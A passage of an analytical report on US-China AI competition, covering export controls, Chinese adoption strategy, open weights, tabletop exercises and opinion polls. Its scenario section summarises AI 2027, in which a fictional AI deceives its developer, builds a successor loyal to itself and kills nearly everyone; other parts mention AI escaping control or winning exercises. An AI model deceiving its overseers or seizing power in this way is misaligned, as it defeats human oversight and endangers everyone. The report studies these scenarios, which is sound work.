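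Transformer has its own interests, since its main funder, as the article discloses, is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The article also wrongly says that the October 2022 controls covered model weights, which were not controlled until the January 2025 framework. Much of it rests on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He also co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), so the two works are not independent evidence. Their evidence that companies promoted the race is strong because it consists largely of public statements and spending, but it is much harder to show from such evidence that officials would have acted differently without the companies.

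Officials can reply that they had good security reasons for the controls all along. Advanced chips help an army design weapons, analyse satellite images and break into computer networks, whether or not anyone builds AGI. A commission chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, and the first controls came out a month before ChatGPT. Most of the administration's alarm about AGI came later, so it is unlikely to have been the main public or political reason for the controls, although a few of the people who designed them may have had AGI in mind.

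The change of government in 2025 is a rough test of how much US chip policy depends on the belief that AGI is near. The new administration included people who rejected that belief, yet it kept the core controls on selling the best chips to China and later extended them to rented computing. This suggests that ordinary military rivalry is enough to sustain those controls. The administration also dropped the worldwide framework and allowed some sales of weaker chips to China. Whether winning means reaching AGI first or selling American technology to the world matters most for these policies. The test is imperfect because the administration also wanted trade deals, disagreed internally about China, and faced strong support for chip controls in Congress.

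Interviews suggest that many officials sincerely believed in the race. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". These officials had little to gain by inventing a motive that so many of them shared, although people leaving office may present their decisions as more coherent than they were. Sincere belief is also compatible with lobbying, since a company only has to convince officials who already fear a rival that its proposals will help.

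## What China and other states are pursuing

The case for racing to AGI depends on a rival that is also racing, and American officials see China as that rival. A few Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and the best Chinese models are only about six months behind the American ones. But the Chinese government's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use.

### Government plans and company ambitions

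In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan called AI Plus, named after the 2015 Internet Plus programme. It aims for 70% penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, Minval's Russian version of a Foreign Policy article. The government hopes to raise industrial productivity, ease demographic problems and spread Chinese technical standards abroad. It is unclear what the percentages measure. If any phone with an AI assistant counts, China could come close to its targets without changing how institutions such as hospitals work.

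Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical products, according to *China is running multiple AI races*, a 2026 commentary from Brookings, an American think tank. For example, ByteDance and ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps on its own, and several robotics firms are trying to mass-produce humanoid robots. The government's latest five-year plan makes "embodied AI", meaning robots, self-driving cars and similar machines, a target industry.

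Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to Congress from April 2026, contrasts Chinese policymakers, who have priorities other than AGI, with companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who do discuss AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors, whose research Transformer draws on, also think the race story may misrepresent what China is trying to do. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, but a country could reach it by using AI better than others, without being first to AGI.

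Williams (2025), in The Washington Quarterly, quotes Xi Jinping calling the struggle for innovation the "front line and main battlefield of international competition". The quote is good evidence that Xi wants China to lead in technology, but innovation covers much more than AGI.

The Chinese army wants AI. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes its September 2025 parade, which included underwater drones, uncrewed ground vehicles and autonomous jets that fly alongside piloted aircraft. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre argue that China's policy of civil-military fusion helps it turn commercial technology into military capability quickly. None of the weapons in the parade requires AGI, but an army that wants them would presumably want AGI too if it seemed achievable.

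A secret military project would not appear in published plans, but one on the American scale would be hard to run without anyone noticing the missing chips. According to Foreign Affairs, American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10%. A Chinese project with a tenth as much computing power as American firms have would therefore need 7% of the world's total, equivalent to 70% of what Chinese firms control. A smaller project would be easier to hide but less likely to win a race.

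In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense, a country is racing if its main aim is to reach AGI first. The public evidence therefore suggests that China is not racing, although some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI.

Still, China might not slow down if the United States did. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, reports that Beijing takes many of the risks seriously. It has pressed employers to slow job losses, and it worries about cybersecurity and social stability. But he thinks Beijing doesn't intend to slow its own progress just because Americans fear losing control of theirs. American restraint might therefore avoid provoking a Chinese race to AGI but not persuade Chinese developers to stop improving their models.

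### Choice or shortage

Chinese companies might be concentrating on cheap models and applications because they lack the computing power for anything else. Estimates of the American advantage in computing power run from about 7 to 1, in The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, to roughly 16 to 1, in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The gap may be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States received 60% to 63% of the world's new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, and 78% in the first half of 2026.

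Chinese companies also have less money. According to the Brookings testimony, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company with less money would have to economise even if AGI were its only goal.

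American Affairs suggests instead that the Chinese state sincerely believes, possibly correctly, that most of the long-term benefits will come from using AI widely. Spending figures cannot settle this, because a developer would spend little whether it was poor or uninterested. Seeing what happens when chips become available would be more useful.

| Evidence | If adoption is a choice | If chips are the constraint |
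|---|---|---|
| What developers do with extra chips | Mostly serve customers and build applications | Mostly train larger general models |
| How the government treats foreign chips | Limits imports if this helps Chinese chipmakers | Imports as many as it can |
| Who gets scarce chips | Manufacturers, robotics firms and public services | A few frontier laboratories |

After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited purchases of the chip to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. A government that expected AGI within two years and thought it would be decisive would be unlikely to restrict purchases of chips its laboratories needed, but one preparing for a ten-year race might, because relying on American chips would let Washington cut it off later. The limits are therefore evidence that Beijing is not in a hurry, but they are weaker evidence about its long-term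 ambitions.

The Freedom Frequency reports that some Chinese researchers think combining AI with robotics is a better route to general intelligence than building better models alone. If they are right, putting AI into factories could be part of the pursuit of AGI, so subsidies for robots would be consistent with either that goal or spreading AI through the economy.

The two explanations probably apply to different groups. A shortage of chips and money explains much of what companies such as DeepSeek do, since DeepSeek's founder wants AGI. It explains less of what the government does, because the government already had its Internet Plus programme seven years before the American chip export controls of 2022.

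### What American pressure has changed

*Corporate shift exposes cracks in US' China tech strategy* (2026), a column in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, claims that American restrictions forced Chinese developers to invent more efficient methods. They have worked hard on efficiency. DeepSeek's V3.2 uses sparse attention, which saves computation by relating each piece of text to only some of the others. Brookings reports that the model nearly matched GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power.

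Alibaba and Moonshot also use quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, one terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits. The quantized model needs fewer chips to run but usually loses some accuracy.

It is harder to show that the controls caused this work. American developers use similar methods to save money, and some of the apparent efficiency may come from distillation. A state newspaper also has an interest in telling Washington that its controls have backfired. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation were slowing Chinese progress within weeks. If that continues, it will be hard to argue that the controls have helped China overall, but a few weeks is too short to tell.

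The evidence for an effect on chip policy is better. China was already subsidising its semiconductor industry before 2022, but the controls gave it more reason to stop depending on American suppliers. China has also been willing to restrict imports of chips that its own developers want, which is hard to explain otherwise. Rhodium Group describes a snowball effect, in which American controls and Chinese responses reinforce each other.

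Rendall and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that American talk of a race will persuade China to start one. So far there is little sign of this in published policy. China's AI Plus plan came out nine months after a US commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and it still concentrated on adoption. Williams, by contrast, sees American policy since 2022 as a response to Xi's ambitions. Each government can cite the other's behaviour, so the order of events alone will not show which is responding to the other.

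### Why Chinese firms publish their weights

Chinese companies have different commercial reasons for publishing models. According to The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, Alibaba published its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud service, while DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. Other companies don't publish, such as ByteDance, which keeps its very popular chatbot Doubao closed.

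A shortage of chips makes publishing model weights more attractive, because a company that lacks the servers to supply foreign customers gives up less revenue by letting them run its model themselves. It can still charge for support or for adapting the model to a customer's business. Open weights also reassure customers who don't want to send data to China. Global Times cites a Financial Times report that DoorDash, Siemens and Airbnb have adopted Chinese tools because they are cheap, capable and sometimes easier to run on a company's own machines.

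These models have spread quickly among developers. Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* reports that Chinese open models grew from 1.2% to 30% of global AI use in 2025, based on data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between many companies' models. The figure leaves out the many people who use ChatGPT directly, so it is better evidence about developers who compare prices than about everyone who uses AI. According to 80,000 Hours, ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users.

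Some Chinese scholars see open models as a way to win influence. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, recommends a "land-grabbing" approach to countries that belong to neither camp, offering them AI at the lowest possible cost and at a loss if necessary. Di often talks to officials, but his advice is not government policy.

Xi's public proposals in 2026 would serve a similar purpose. The Daily Jagran reports that he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He offered to help developing countries build their capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". At the BRICS summit in New Delhi, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the group.

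Developing countries could benefit from this. China's companies would also gain users, its technical standards would spread, and Xi could present China as generous at a time when Washington was restricting access. Beijing could easily support an open-source community, because Chinese companies already publish their models, but a shared cloud would require chips, which China is short of. The amount of computing power China gives to other countries will therefore be a better measure of its commitment than the speeches.

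China may also become less open. In *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*, Hsu wrote in August that Chinese authorities had reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to some Chinese models. He thinks China's openness was always going to be temporary. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, in November, so any restrictions had not yet affected it. But the commercial reasons for publishing will weaken if Chinese companies get enough chips to serve foreign customers themselves.

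If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, China would keep its capabilities while users elsewhere lost access to new models. American analysts would also lose much of their best evidence about Chinese progress and might then overestimate it, as their predecessors overestimated the Soviet missile force.

### Talent, electricity, data and adoption

People who accept that Chinese models are behind often argue that China's other strengths will soon put it ahead. Qian thinks they often confuse ambitions with achievements, or resources with usable capabilities.

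**Talent.** Some well-known researchers, such as Moonshot's chief executive Yang Zhilin, have returned to China from the United States. Qian replies that a few examples do not amount to a brain drain, and that people of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Her figures mostly cover researchers who had already moved there, so they could miss a change among those who never leave China. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that a growing number of them stay there to work. The United States may therefore keep its current Chinese researchers while attracting fewer new ones.

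**Electricity.** China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, according to The Freedom Frequency. Qian answers that China generates less electricity per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. The per-person comparison is weak, because a data centre needs spare power in one place, regardless of the country's population. Her argument about chips is much stronger, because a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, with cooling and other equipment, would need about 1.4 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the capacity China has added. Electricity could become a major advantage for China if it solved its chip shortage, or if American developers had chips they could not power.

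**Data.** Language models learn mostly from the web, and Qian notes that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so China's surveillance system and huge population may help its developers less than expected. Chinese platforms such as WeChat also block outside crawlers, and companies have little reason to share data with one another. China may do better with data from its factories and logistics networks, which Beijing has treated as an economic resource since 2020. Such data would help more with specialised industrial models and robots than with a general model.

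**Adoption.** The November 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs that puts the United States ahead, which Minval published in Russian, offers these comparisons:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' use of cloud services | More than twice China's rate | Lower |
| Market for business software | About ten times China's | Smaller |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2023–2024 | 150 | 38 |
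| Doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 2022 | About 34,000 | About 50,000 |

American hospitals can add AI to the electronic records that 95% of the country's doctors already use, while many rural Chinese hospitals still keep records on paper. The essay also warns that central planning can slow adoption. For example, AI Plus lists "global cooperation" as a priority, so local officials might spend money on it that would do more good in health care. Jeffrey Ding, whose theory of adoption supports much of this argument, told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies through its economy.

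Most of these figures measure the conditions for adoption rather than the use of AI, and some are several years old. Direct evidence of use is mixed. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a McKinsey survey that found the two countries almost level, but also a Microsoft estimate that 26.3% of people in the United States use AI, compared with 15.4% in China. If Microsoft's figures are right, China would still have more than twice as many users, because its population is about four times as large.

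Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and China specialist, said in October that China was many steps ahead in applying AI to the real economy. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) also suggests China may be years ahead, citing its factories, ports and power grids. Patterson and Mallaby's *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It* questions the assumption that America is bound to win economically. China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, according to The Cipher Brief, though this partly reflects the size of its manufacturing sector, and many industrial robots use little AI.

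Both sides could be right about different parts of the economy. The United States seems to be ahead in office software and health care, and China in factories and robots. The Chinese public is also more enthusiastic about AI. In a Stanford survey that The Freedom Frequency cites, 84% were optimistic about it, more than double the American share. That enthusiasm should make adoption easier, but it will not supply missing infrastructure, such as electronic records in rural clinics.

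### Countries that depend on others' models

Most countries cannot afford to train frontier models and worry about relying on the two that can. In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) warn that competition between the United States and China could leave most other countries behind. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June gave these countries a concrete reason to worry. Within days, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released the open-weight GLM-5.2, and Chinese state media contrasted its openness with the American order, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026).

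Open weights also appeal to countries with little money. Munga (2026) explains in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers choose models by affordability, access and agency. Kahl and Mitre write that American companies invest mostly in wealthy countries, while China offers poorer ones subsidised infrastructure and good enough systems. They fear that Chinese surveillance and censorship will spread with this technology. Developers who download a Chinese model and run it locally avoid sending data to China, but the model may still give censored answers unless they retrain it.

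India is trying to build some AI capacity of its own. The Daily Jagran reports that the IndiaAI Mission, which the government launched in March 2024, has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, or about $1.25 billion at the time. It pays for computing power, datasets, start-ups and training. The budget equals roughly 15 hours of the capital spending that the four largest American cloud companies planned for 2026. That is far too little to compete in a race to AGI, but it could pay for useful models in Indian languages and for servers on which Indian researchers can run open models.

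In February 2025 the European Commission said it would try to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Europe also has its own AI developer, Mistral, a French company founded in 2023 that publishes the weights of many of its models. Mistral's largest shareholder since 2025 has been ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the United States and China both need to make advanced chips. Even so, Europe's new computing centres will rely mainly on American-designed chips.

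The Gulf states have money and energy, but they too depend on American chips. A research institute in Abu Dhabi published its Falcon models as open weights in 2023, and in May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus there. The campus needs American chips, which the US government can refuse to license for export. Owning the campus gives the Emirates some bargaining power, but much less independence than the project's size suggests.

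National data centres and downloaded models protect a country against suddenly losing access to AI, but less well against hidden faults, since governments that all build on the same Qwen model share its flaws. Using models from several unrelated developers would help more, provided someone can test them and services can switch between them quickly.

Wider access also gives stronger tools to criminals who attack these countries. Anthropic's programme for defenders left out most countries, and a hospital in an excluded country may get a capable model for defence only when attackers get the same one. Such a country can therefore end up dependent on a foreign government's decisions if capabilities stay concentrated, or with too little time to prepare if they spread quickly.

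Countries without frontier developers can still influence safety. The EU's AI Act requires developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, even when they publish the weights. Regulators cannot recall a file that people have already downloaded, but a company that wants European customers has a reason to comply. Governments can also test models themselves. An institute in Delhi or Nairobi can examine an open-weight model without permission, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed one before release.

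## Simulation games, scenarios and opinion surveys

No official has faced a rival that seemed close to AGI, so policy records cannot show how officials would respond. Some researchers ask people to play through such a crisis, and others write out how one might unfold. Pollsters ask the public how much caution it would accept. These methods can show how people reason about a race and which paths they find plausible, but they don't predict what will happen.

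### Games about a race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. In 2024 its facilitators drew lessons from 43 games they had run over four years, with players ranging from students to people working in government and industry. Races between teams were destabilising, and good outcomes usually depended on rivals cooperating. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity was also very important.

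The rules probably contributed to these results. The designers wanted to explore a race, so players start on rival teams and know that powerful AI is the prize, much like the competitors in a formal model. They have little time to build trust, and a war in the game harms nobody. The facilitators also drew their lessons from experience, without a comparison group that played under different rules. The racing is therefore weak evidence about how real governments would behave. The players' repeated attempts to reach agreements are more interesting because the game was about racing, although people who attend such events may care more about AI safety than most officials do.

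RAND runs exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play the president's most senior security advisers. Girven, who works on them, sees them as evidence about "the human side of AGI policy". Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that a set of ten exercises on AI and biological threats had 119 participants, including senior government officials.

In the Two Moonshots exercise, which RAND ran six times, American intelligence first reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for help. Participants often recommended investment and looser energy regulations, and looked for ways to give AI companies sensitive or even classified data. Although they had the same briefing, their advice on China depended on what they already feared. Predd and colleagues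 report that those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

The exercise assumes the Chinese programme exists, although China's published plans are mostly about adoption. The programme's imagined budget is about 16 times China's private AI investment in 2025. Participants discussed whether such a programme could meet its deadline. But intelligence can be wrong, as it was about the missile gap, so a useful second version would later tell half the groups that theirs was. If those groups still recommended racing, the reported Chinese programme would not be the main reason for their advice.

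The result can also depend on which country's leaders are cautious. In one run of a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project, the American leadership was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and humans stayed in control. In another run, China had those qualities instead, but it had much less leverage, and the AI systems won easily. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that results may depend heavily on how the organisers cast the leading roles.

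### The two endings of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project is better known for *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals the weights of one of its models. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain's staff have evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese rival only about two months behind.

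In the race ending, the committee applies quick fixes and carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to itself. The American and Chinese governments fear each other, so each gives its AI more power, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who confirm that it has been deceiving the company. OpenBrain then builds replacements whose reasoning people can read, keeps them under control and reaches superintelligence safely.

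The endings diverge because of one decision, but in the slowdown ending the US also needs a way to stay ahead of China. The government gives OpenBrain computing power taken from its American competitors, which raises the company's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The story avoids an AI takeover by creating the kind of single project that Davidson and colleagues warn about, and a small group ends up with enormous power. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were not recommending this path. The slowdown also works within months, but it might take two or three years if the AI safety researcher's guess about leads is right.

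In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. In the scenario, the committee makes its decision about 30 months after the April 2025 publication date. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the decision would come after about 46 months, in early 2029. Progress may not continue at that rate, and Kokotajlo and colleagues had described 2027 as closer to their most likely year than to their median.

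These grades cover the early technical predictions and offer almost no evidence about whether an AI would deceive its developer so successfully or how a committee would vote. Gan's model of competing laboratories relies on a scenario from the same forecasting group, so it does not independently confirm the story.

### Whether being first would be enough

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and uses what it calls "informed speculation" to consider how the United States or China might gain or lose power. AGI could speed up economic growth, give a state more influence over the information people see, and provide new military capabilities. It could also escape human control or have political effects that weaken a government.

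These mechanisms can work against the country that gets AGI first. Automation might make it richer but leave so many people without work that its politics becomes unstable. If it lost control of its AI, it might be the first victim. Partly for these reasons, CNAS concludes that reaching AGI first would not be enough for dominance, and it recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society.

Each government's choices change as AGI gets closer. CNAS distinguishes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. But AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight, in which case neither government would know which phase it was in. A government might then attack a rival that was years from success, or fail to notice that it was already behind.

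CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. This makes sense only if a country that comes second can still catch up, and China could make the same plan. CNAS also wants an exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which would directly test the dispute over preventive attacks, at least for American officials. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China. CNAS thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the main goal of China's AI community, whereas it is the main goal in Silicon Valley.

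Kahl and Mitre also argue that being first is not enough. They describe five races between the United States and China. Four are over AI invention, its use in national security, its use across the economy, and the supply of the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should avoid. They see a narrow American lead in invention and a much weaker position in the others. They are arguing about what power consists of, and like the CNAS study, they do not show how quickly AGI could change that.

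### Belief in a race with China

Most Americans believe that an AI race exists, but few think the United States is leading it. In a Gallup poll, 85% agreed that countries were already competing for the most advanced AI, and 79% thought it important for the United States to be ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, in which 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% thought the countries were about equal, and 33% were unsure.

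This belief contradicts measurements of AI models, and it is not new. In a 2018 survey described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 52% of Americans rated China's AI research above average or best in the world, while 46% rated American research that highly. A politician who wanted to give up part of the American lead for safety would first have to persuade most voters that the lead existed.

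Polls differ on how much Americans care about leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% of 2,000 respondents gave American leadership the highest score on a scale from 0 to 10, and 72% gave it at least 6. It calls this a resounding yes to the view that the race is must-win. Pew Research Center offered verbal choices, and only 43% called leadership extremely or very important. Neither question mentioned a trade-off, so the answers do not show what people would give up for a lead.

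Competition with China looks less important when people rate it alongside other goals. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

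### Whether a rival changes the answer

Polls that make people choose usually find a majority for caution, whether or not the question mentions a rival. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a question that did not mention China, and Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports one that did. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters about several policies on 10 and 11 June 2026. An earlier poll by the institute, reported by TIME in 2024, offered a sharper choice about China.

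| Poll | Cautious option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | Develop AI slowly and get it right the first time | Develop it quickly, even with mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, to manage risks to the US | Develop it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| TIME, 2024 | Use the US advantage to stop any country building very powerful AI | Build it as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
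| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% to 17% |

The first two results are almost the same, which suggests that mentioning China made little difference. But the polls had different samples and wording, and the cautious option in the December poll included a promise to protect the United States. Support for caution was lower in the 2024 poll, but the cautious option there went much further, so the mention of China may not explain the drop.

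Voters' answers depended on the alternative they were offered. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% chose a ban over mandatory standards. Someone citing just one of these results could claim that Americans want to stop AI or that they reject stopping it. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution and used an opt-in online panel, which are further reasons not to rely on its exact percentages.

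*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports the answers of 2,702 registered voters to a more direct question in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. A 2025 survey by the same company found that most voters also wanted to maintain that lead and slow China down. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but also to develop it faster than China. These wishes are compatible if the United States is far enough ahead to slow down and keep its lead, or if China slows down too.

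America's New Majority Project, a political group, reached a different conclusion from an earlier poll. A plurality of its respondents thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. The group says the threat from China can soften support for restrictions, though even in its poll only a minority wanted rapid development.

A good test would mention China to a randomly chosen half of respondents and compare their answers with the other half's. The experiment that GovAI describes came close, but it told everyone that an arms race with China was beginning. It then showed some respondents an official's argument for staying ahead, others a warning from Elon Musk that the race could cause a catastrophic war, and others a similar warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking with an appeal to common humanity. The official's argument had little effect.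 Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, while Hawking's had no clear effect.

That difference could come from the speaker, the wording or chance. Three messages and two questions gave six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would look significant at the usual 5% threshold about a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that a single argument can turn people for or against a race. It cannot show how people respond when they first hear of a rival, or after years of hearing about one.

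Respondents to these polls were not told how much slower AI development would be or what people would lose. Someone who accepts stricter rules may be imagining a few weeks of testing, and might answer differently if the question described a two-year delay and a Chinese model being the first to find flaws in American power grids.

### Other countries, researchers and open release

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules for AI to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in China and the United States, the countries whose agreement would matter most. However, preferring national rules does not imply support for racing, since a country can also use them to slow its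 own developers.

AI researchers are more divided than the public. Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 and asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. The question did not mention China, and some researchers may have changed their minds since then because of newer models. The 2026 employees' letter in favour of pacing is more recent, but it cannot show how common that view is, because only people who agreed had a reason to sign.

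There is less evidence about open release. The 2024 poll in TIME found doubts about open-source AI among American voters, but it predates the strongest Chinese open models and the dispute over Kimi K3. Most voters also have little reason to know how publishing weights differs from offering a chatbot. A better survey would explain the difference and test whether the explanation changes people's answers.
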